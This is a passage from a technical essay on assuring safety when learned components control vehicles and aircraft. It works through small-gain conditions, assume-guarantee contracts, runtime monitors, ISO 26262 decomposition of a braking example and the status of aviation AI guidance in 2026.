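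The five actions are the same in both designs. A computer can check a given division in time proportional to the size of the safe set, but checking every possible division soon becomes impractical. Designers should at least check the ownership map they have chosen, particularly where an actuator has no fallback, as with the example vehicle's steering motor.

### Small-gain conditions

Worst-case analysis ignores the fact that the other component usually reacts in a limited way. A small-gain condition makes use of that limit. In the coupled loops, suppose x₂ never exceeds some size S. The first loop halves its own error every period and receives at most cS from the second, so it settles within

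cS / (1 − 0.5) = 2cS.

The factor 2c is the first loop's gain and, by symmetry, the second's. A disturbance that travels once round both loops comes back multiplied by 2c × 2c, and the pair is stable if this product is below 1, which means c < 0.5. This condition gives the same limit here as the eigenvalues, and engineers can check the condition from one number per loop without a model of the whole system.

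The condition is usually too strict, because gains measure the size of an influence but not its direction. Suppose x₁ pushes x₂ down instead of up, so that the second equation becomes x₂′ = −0.6x₁ + 0.5x₂. The combined size of the errors then shrinks by about 22 per cent each period, but the gains are still 1.2 each, so the design still fails the condition.

*Small-Gain Theorem for Safety Verification of Interconnected Systems* (Lyu, Xu and Hong, 2020) uses a similar condition to build a safe set for two connected systems from the safe set of each. A later version, *Small-Gain Theorem for Safety Verification under High-Relative-Degree Constraints* (Lyu, Xu and Hong, 2022), applies the method to two inverted pendulums on carts, which have separate controllers and are joined by a spring. Each controller can affect the other pendulum through the spring, even if the controllers exchange no information.

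The most general of these results is Wang, Liu and Jiang (2026), in *Input-to-State Safety and Small-Gain Theorems for Large-Scale Nonlinear Systems*. They give each safety requirement a margin that is negative when the system violates the requirement. A gain function γ₁₂ then gives the lowest value to which a violation of requirement 2 can pull margin 1. For two requirements, the condition is

γ₁₂(γ₂₁(s)) > s for every s < 0.

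The condition is that a violation must come back smaller after going round the cycle. If a violation of either requirement causes one half as large in the other, a shortfall of 1 m returns as 0.25 m and the condition holds. If it causes one 1.2 times as large, the shortfall returns as 1.44 m and the condition fails. With more than two requirements, the condition must hold for every cycle of influence.

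Wang and colleagues need the condition only for negative margins, whereas some earlier theorems also required it for positive ones. This suits controllers that do nothing until danger is near. They apply their theorem to a group of mobile robots, each of which moves away from any obstacle or other robot that comes too close. These rules can conflict, because a robot that backs away from its neighbour may approach a wall, and the researchers point out that some settings of the controller fail. The theorem covers settings that meet the condition. It allows margins to dip slightly below zero under disturbance, so designers must require slightly larger distances than are actually needed. The robots in the model can also change velocity instantly, which a car cannot do.

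The gains of learned components are hard to find. A gain measured in tests may underestimate the gain on untested inputs, and a proven upper bound for a large network may be too high to satisfy the condition.

### Contracts between components

An assume-guarantee contract gives each component a promise to keep and lists what it may assume about the others. For the example vehicle, the steering component could promise to keep sideways acceleration at or below 4.6 m/s², and the speed side could promise never to brake harder than 5 m/s². Since

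4.6² + 5² ≈ 46.2 and 6.86² ≈ 47.1,

the tyres can deliver both at once, and the brake monitor can keep its 43.22 m threshold. The two teams can then verify their components separately.

The components' guarantees depend on each other. Sideways acceleration is v²/r at speed v in a turn of radius r, so the steering component's guarantee could fail if the speed component accelerates in a bend. The contract must therefore also limit the car's forward acceleration to 3 m/s². Speed can then rise by at most 0.3 m/s in a 0.1 s period, so at 20 m/s the steering component must choose a radius of at least 20.3²/4.6, or about 90 m.

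The reasoning is sound, though it looks circular, if each promise for the next period relies only on what the other side has done up to now. Both promises hold at the start, so both hold after one period, then after two, and so on. If each promise relied on the other being kept at the same instant, neither could be established first.

Nobody can prove that a large learned steering component will keep the car's lateral acceleration within 4.6 m/s². A short conventional program between the component and the steering motor can enforce the limit by reducing any command that would exceed it at the current speed. This reduces the car's ability to swerve. At 20 m/s, moving 2 m sideways with constant acceleration takes about 16 m of road at 6 m/s² and about 19 m at 4.6 m/s². In a few situations, the extra distance will cause a collision that the car could have avoided without the limit.

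### Checking assumptions during operation

The contract also assumes that μ is 0.7. On a wet road with μ = 0.5, the tyres can provide only 4.9 m/s² of total acceleration, less than the fallback controller expects even on a straight road. Engineers can have the vehicle test such assumptions while it drives.

Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, describe how to do this for an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. Verification of the vehicle before launch rests on six assumptions:

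- The vehicle starts from a state that the verification covered.
- It responds to commands as the model predicts.
- The distance to a detected obstacle is accurate within a set error.
- So are the range and heading to the pipeline.
- The detector misses no obstacle.
- It reports no obstacle that is not there.

A separate monitor estimates the probability that each assumption holds. A logical formula then selects the ones that matter at the moment. When the vehicle has detected an obstacle, for instance, the assumption about missed obstacles is irrelevant. (The formula printed in the paper swaps the last two assumptions, which contradicts the explanation beside it and is presumably a slip.)

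If two assumptions each hold with probability 0.99, both hold with probability 0.9801 only if they are independent. They may not be, since murky water can make a detector both miss obstacles and report ones that aren't there. Designers who know nothing about the dependence can still add the failure probabilities, which shows that both assumptions hold with probability at least 0.98. Ruchkin and colleagues plan to model the dependence to get a tighter figure. Their position paper reports no measurements and leaves open what the vehicle should do when confidence drops.

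That gap is serious in the tyre example. A car travelling at 20 m/s towards an obstacle 50 m away needs 40 m to stop on a straight path. If the steering component suddenly corners at 6 m/s², the stopping distance rises to about 60 m. An accelerometer would detect the broken assumption at once, but the car already can't stop in time unless the swerve ends. Checking works for conditions that change slowly enough to leave time for a response, such as a road that gradually gets wetter. Designers need to enforce assumptions about anything that another component can change within one control period.

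### Certificates for the whole system

Separate safety proofs can also require commands that cannot be carried out together. A steering monitor may require 6 m/s² to keep the vehicle in its lane while the brake monitor requires 5 m/s². The tyres could supply either one but not both, which would take 7.8 m/s². A joint certificate avoids this by proving safety for the combined state of all the components, but it takes far more computation. If engineers divide each of three state variables into 100 values, one component has a million states to examine, while two components with three variables each have a trillion.

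Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, try to keep joint certificates affordable for learned controllers. They train a controller for each vehicle or robot together with a safety margin hᵢ, itself a neural network, that depends only on that member and its neighbours. Every margin must satisfy

ḣᵢ ≥ Σⱼ μᵢⱼhⱼ, with μᵢⱼ ≥ 0 whenever j ≠ i,

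where ḣᵢ is the margin's rate of change and the μᵢⱼ are fixed weights. Suppose hᵢ falls to zero while all the other margins are zero or positive. Its own term vanishes and no other term is negative, so hᵢ cannot fall any further. If every margin starts at zero or above, they all stay there. A verification program searches for states that break the condition, and training continues with those states as examples until it finds none.

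Zhou and colleagues tested the method in simulation on four robots moving in formation past three obstacles, and on platoons of cars. Training and verification took about 37 minutes for a platoon of three following cars and two hours for six, but timed out for 30 and 300. They therefore reused the three-car certificate for the larger platoons, with no further training.

With the cooperative certificates, the platoon's average time to collision was 16 per cent longer than with certificates that treated each car alone, and 2 per cent longer than with the original learned controller. Cars followed their target speed 12 per cent less accurately than with the original controller. These averages could hide a rare near miss, and the researchers do not report how often runs ended safely. They leave delays, disturbances and real hardware to future work.

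The step from three cars to 300 needs more support. The reuse theorem applies only when every member of the new system corresponds to a different member of the old one, which is impossible if the new system is larger. The safety condition probably does carry over, because it involves only a car and its neighbours, but stability may not. For example, suppose the coupled loops are arranged in a row and each disturbs the loops next to it with strength c = 0.3. A row of up to four loops is stable and a row of five or more is not, even though every loop has the same kind of neighbours. A platoon in which each car reacts only to cars ahead has no such cycles of disturbance, but engineers should check this for each design before they rely on reuse.

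Other learned certificates have a weaker basis. Bhave and Khound (2026) observe in *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* that nobody had formally verified earlier learned barriers that many agents share, so the evidence that those barriers transfer comes from experiments. They prove conditions under which a barrier learned for one obstacle works for others, but check those conditions only on samples. They also assume that one command satisfies every obstacle's constraint at once, the assumption that fails for the tyres.

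### One coordinating controller

The most direct remedy is to have one controller command all the coupled actuators. On an aircraft, that controller could use thrust to set the total energy and pitch to divide that energy between height and speed, so that neither command disturbs what the other controls. In a car, it could plan steering and braking together so that their combined demand never exceeds the tyres' grip. Rushby favours this approach for aircraft.

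Giving one learned component ownership of the steering, throttle and brakes also removes the protection that the ownership map was meant to provide. A single training error can then cause the component to misuse all three, and no access table can prevent it.

One compromise is to leave each actuator under its existing controller and add a small conventional program that divides the grip between them. The program could normally allow 4.6 m/s² for cornering and 5 m/s² for braking, and change the shares in an emergency, when a car may need to brake in a straight line or swerve without braking. Limiters on each actuator would enforce the shares. Engineers would have to verify the program as thoroughly as the brake manager, because a wrong division could leave the fallback controller without enough grip to stop the car.

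## When isolation permits a lower assurance level for a learned component

Isolation also determines how much evidence a manufacturer must produce. Partitions let engineers set each program's assurance level by the harm it could still do when isolated. Without them, every program on the example vehicle's computer would need the assurance level of the most critical one, which the neural networks and the Linux system beneath them could not meet.

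### Levels and partitions in aviation

DO-178C, the guidance that regulators accept for airborne software, has five levels. Level A applies to software whose malfunction could contribute to a catastrophic failure, Level C to major failures, and Level E to software with no effect on safety. Level A software must meet 71 objectives, Level C software 62, and Level D software 26.

Rushby, writing about the previous edition, observes that without internal partitions all the software in an autopilot is likely to need Level A. This discourages manufacturers from adding anything inessential, even features that could improve safety, such as continuous self-tests or advisory messages to the pilot. With partitions, they could develop each addition to the assurance level it needs and concentrate their effort on the critical code.

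In return, DO-178C requires the software that provides the partitioning to meet the level of the most critical program it protects. DO-297, guidance from 2005 on shared avionics computers, divides the evidence among the platform's supplier, the developers of each program and the integrator. If the example vehicle followed this scheme, a team that replaced the camera network would have to produce its own evidence again and repeat the integrator's timing tests, but not redo the kernel's proofs.

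A lower assurance level helps a learned component less than might be expected. At Level A, tests must show that each condition in the code can independently change the outcome of a decision. At Level C, they only have to execute every statement. A neural network's code consists mostly of a few loops of multiplication and addition, so a test with a single image may execute nearly every statement but provide almost no evidence of how the network will handle the next image. Level C also still requires engineers to trace source code to detailed requirements, which a trained network does not have. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) says DO-178 is inadequate for such systems because they are developed from data rather than requirements.

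### What a monitor changes

Partitioning does not lower the assurance level of software that legitimately commands a critical actuator, because the speed component, for example, can still send the brakes a wrong command through its own port. DO-178C has a separate provision for monitors, which lets a monitored program take the level for loss of its function instead of the level for malfunction. The monitor takes the higher level. It must detect the relevant failures, and no failure it guards against may disable it.

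ARP4754, the guideline for developing whole aircraft systems, limits how far isolation can lower a component's assurance level. If independent parts protect against a catastrophic failure, manufacturers may develop one part to Level A and the others to Level C, or two parts to Level B. No contributing part may go below Level C, however good the monitor is.

ASTM F3269, first published in 2017 for unmanned aircraft, permits a complex function without conventional assurance to operate if it is guarded by a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions that do have such assurance. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration at Collins Aerospace that applied the 2017 version to an aircraft taxiing system with a neural network. Cofer's team used several different monitors, generated critical components from formal specifications,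 and assembled the safety argument from a model of the architecture. Cofer reports that the system stayed safe despite defects in the network, though his summary gives no failure rates.

### Decomposition in road vehicles

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, rates each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily people can avoid it. The rating is either QM, for which ordinary quality management is enough, or an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the most demanding.

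Two parts of ISO 26262 permit a lower assurance level for a component, and they require different evidence. One lets software of different levels share a computer if engineers show freedom from interference, meaning that no failure in one element can cause another to fail in a way that violates a safety requirement. The standard groups the relevant software faults into memory, timing and information exchange, so partitioning provides most of this evidence.

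Decomposition divides one safety requirement between redundant elements, each of which must be able to satisfy it alone. An ASIL D requirement can become a pair of requirements at levels C and A, B and B, or D and QM. Engineers write the original level in brackets, as in QM(D), and must still test the combined elements at that level. Decomposition requires the elements to be independent, which means they must have both freedom from interference and no shared cause that could defeat them both.

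### One decomposition of the example vehicle's braking

Suppose the engineers rate failing to brake for a stationary obstacle as ASIL D. They assign QM(D) to the speed component and D(D) to the monitor, the fallback controller and the brake manager. Since the speed component's half of the argument now carries no weight, the other half has to support every claim:

| Claim | Evidence | Level |
|---|---|---|
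| Only authorised partitions can send brake commands | Verified kernel, independent check of the address tables, attempts to use another partition's port | D |
| The monitor, fallback controller and brake manager run on time | Interference analysis, timing tests with the camera network running | D |
| The monitor switches while the car can still stop | Proof of the switching rule, tests of the braking and acceleration it assumes | D |
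| The measured gap is accurate enough | Tests of the sensor and all the software between it and the monitor | D |
| The fallback controller stops the car | Verified code, brake tests, engine cut-off at the handover, limits on cornering | D |
| No shared cause defeats both halves | Dependent-failure analysis | D |
| The speed component drives acceptably | Ordinary development and testing | QM |

The camera network in the example vehicle cannot be given a lower assurance level, because the accuracy of the gap depends on the obstacle distances the network supplies to the monitor. The network would have to meet ASIL D. The designers could instead give the monitor a LiDAR and a conventional detection algorithm, as Nesti and colleagues did for their rover.

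Even then, the camera network might not get a lower level, because the steering component also relies on it and the steering motor has no monitor or fallback. If steering off the road is an ASIL D hazard too, both the steering component and the camera network keep that level until someone adds a way to steer safely without them.

The monitor would not prevent needless full braking, because the car could still stop safely for anything ahead, so this decomposition does not cover that hazard. If engineers rate the hazard as ASIL C, the speed component needs ASIL C for it, even though it needs only QM(D) for failing to brake. They could have the brake manager limit the speed component's braking to 3 m/s² and reserve harder braking for the fallback controller, which should lower the hazard's rating. From 20 m/s, the speed component would then need about 67 m to stop instead of 40 m, and the monitor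 would take over more often when the speed component braked late.

### Cascading and common-cause failures

In a cascading failure, one element's failure causes another's. The main purpose of partitioning is to prevent this, for example by stopping the steering component from overwriting the fallback controller's memory and disabling it. Even perfect partitions can't prevent a common-cause failure, because neither element's failure causes the other's.

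The example vehicle's clearest common cause of failure is its single computer. A power failure would stop the speed component, the monitor and the fallback controller together. The designers need something outside the computer, such as a separately powered brake unit that slows the car when commands stop arriving.

Engineers use dependent-failure analysis to search for both kinds of failure. ISO 26262 suggests looking for coupling factors, which include shared resources, shared information inputs, components of identical type and "systematic coupling", such as the same development tools. Engineers list what each pair of elements claimed to be independent has in common, then either remove each shared factor or show that it cannot make both elements fail. The calculation for the shared feature extractor shows how much one missed factor can matter.

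Installing a second copy of the same network does not provide independence. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, cite operating experience from nuclear plants, where the main common-cause concern is software faults shared by identical copies and the usual defence is to use different designs. In CARLA, different detectors still made overlapping errors, so this defence is only partial for learned components.

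The standards vary in how much help they give with influences that the access table permits:

| Standard | Shared data | Shared training | Coupling through the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C and DO-297 | Prevent corruption, but not false values from an authorised sender | No specific method | Left to the aircraft's safety assessment |
| ASTM F3269 | Requires trustworthy inputs for the monitor | No specific method | Covered only if the recovery function's design allows for it |
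| ISO 26262 | A coupling factor to analyse | Arguably a systematic coupling, but with no way to measure it | Left to hazard analysis of the whole vehicle |

ISO 26262 covers only hazards caused by malfunctions. A neural network that misses a white lorry in a camera image may be running exactly as its developers built it. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from that kind of insufficiency.

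Plant coupling is easy to overlook because it can occur even when every component meets its own requirements. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) classifies accidents caused by unexpected interactions between correctly working components as system failures, including the crashes involving the Boeing 737's MCAS software. It attributes such failures partly to analysts drawing the system's boundary too narrowly. An analysis of the brakes would make this mistake if it left out the steering component's use of the tyres' grip.

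### The rules for learned components in late 2026

By late 2026, aviation and automotive bodies had produced several guidance documents, plans and drafts specifically for learned components, but none was binding. EASA (2026) listed its own texts in a paper for a September conference of civil aviation directors, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gave the status of the standard that this European body is writing with SAE International.

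| Text | Status | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 (March 2024) | Final guidance | Learned systems that assist people or act under their oversight |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 (June 2026) | Consultation draft | Adds reinforcement learning and operation with little or no human intervention |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 (November 2025) | Proposed specifications | Trustworthiness of AI in aviation |
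| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 | Development and assurance of aeronautical systems with machine learning |
| FAA roadmap for AI safety assurance (2024) | Plan for developing methods | AI in aviation |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (December 2024) | Published specification, not yet a full international standard | AI in road vehicles |

EASA sorts applications into levels by the role left to people. A learned autothrottle that acts under a pilot's oversight would be Level 2. An unsupervised aircraft version of the speed component would be Level 3, which only the draft Issue 03 covers. EASA accepted comments on that draft until 12 August 2026. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the narrower formal proposal prepares for Levels 1 and 2, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply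 the general framework to each area of aviation. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the agency was still moving towards those requirements.

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a slide deck for an FAA meeting, describes their committee's standard. Draft 7 of the standard covered only supervised learning that finishes before the system enters service, and it could not be used for items above Level C. These limits exclude the pendulum network, which came from an evolutionary search, and the retraining in service that Neural Simplex relies on. Together with ARP4754's minimum, they presumably mean that a learned component that contributes to a catastrophic failure must be Level C and an independent part must be Level A.

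The draft treats one or more models and the data processing they need as a single "machine learning constituent". The example's shared extractor and its two output heads would probably form one constituent, so the more critical output would set the assurance level for both. This is sensible because both outputs depend on the extractor. The slides describe no equivalent rule for separate constituents trained on the same data.

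The committee had planned to publish in June 2026, after dealing with about 1,800 comments from its first ballot. Publication alone will not make the standard an accepted route to certification. Pai (2023) explained in *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates* that the committee intended regulators to endorse it as an acceptable means of compliance. An analysis of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027.

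The FAA's roadmap distinguishes learned systems, which stay fixed in service, from learning systems, which continue to change, but it does not specify what evidence manufacturers should submit. Research for the agency continues. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) used a system that aligns an aircraft with the runway to test a method based on Overarching Properties. These properties replace long lists of objectives with three claims: engineers have specified the right behaviour, the system implements it, and anything extra in the implementation does no unacceptable harm. The last claim looks especially difficult to establish for a network whose individual parameters have no known purpose.

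For cars, ISO/PAS 8800 builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 and covers both malfunctions and inadequate outputs of AI components. It also calls for developers to manage datasets throughout their life cycle, which should help engineers discover when two supposedly independent components were trained on the same images.

### Does a monitor remove the need for evidence about the network?

Bloomfield and Rushby argue for relying on the network as little as possible. Critical systems may have to fail less than once in a billion demands. Testing alone cannot show this, so engineers normally also need a near-complete understanding of how the system works, which nobody has for a large network. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore prefer to put the network behind simpler guards, much as engineers already do with commercial software of uncertain origin. Grosvenor and colleagues, who develop a commercial system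 on this principle, go further and argue that a learned model must never decide what counts as safe. A network's confidence score cannot replace an outside check, because the network can assign high confidence to a wrong answer in conditions its training did not cover.

The opposing view is that the network needs its own evidence. EASA asks for data that represent the conditions of use, tests of robustness and proof that the model performs its intended function. The draft ARP6983 likewise sets objectives for the learned component, even at the lower assurance levels. One argument for this view is that many guards themselves need learned perception. The National Academies give the example of a driving system restricted to motorways in good daytime weather. If it uses a learned component to check for fog, that component's errors can let the car operate in conditions it was not verified for.

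Bloomfield and Rushby accept this point. They describe the two views as ends of a spectrum and propose layers of guards. Each guard that uses learned perception has a simpler or different guard behind it, and the last layer is conventional.

The case for separate evidence is stronger when the fallback is dangerous. A train that fails can usually stop safely, but full braking on a motorway can cause a rear-end collision, and an aircraft cannot stop in the air. Each intervention carries some risk, even if the monitor was right to intervene. If interventions happen r times an hour and each causes a crash with probability q, they cause rq crashes an hour on average.

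Suppose the designers allow one such crash in 10 million hours and q is 1 in 10,000. The monitor may then intervene at most once in 1,000 hours. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, engineers need about 3,000 representative hours without an intervention. Without a monitor, they would need about 30 million hours without a crash to show the same safety by testing alone. The monitor makes testing practical, but engineers still need the evidence because a network that triggers interventions too often would exceed the limit. If one intervention in ten caused a crash, the requirement would rise to 3 million hours.

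A gentler fallback would make each intervention safer, but the monitor would intervene more often. If the example's fallback controller braked at 2.5 m/s² instead of 5 m/s², the monitor would have to switch to it at a gap of about 84 m instead of 43 m when the vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s. Many of those interventions would be for obstacles that the speed component was about to brake for anyway.
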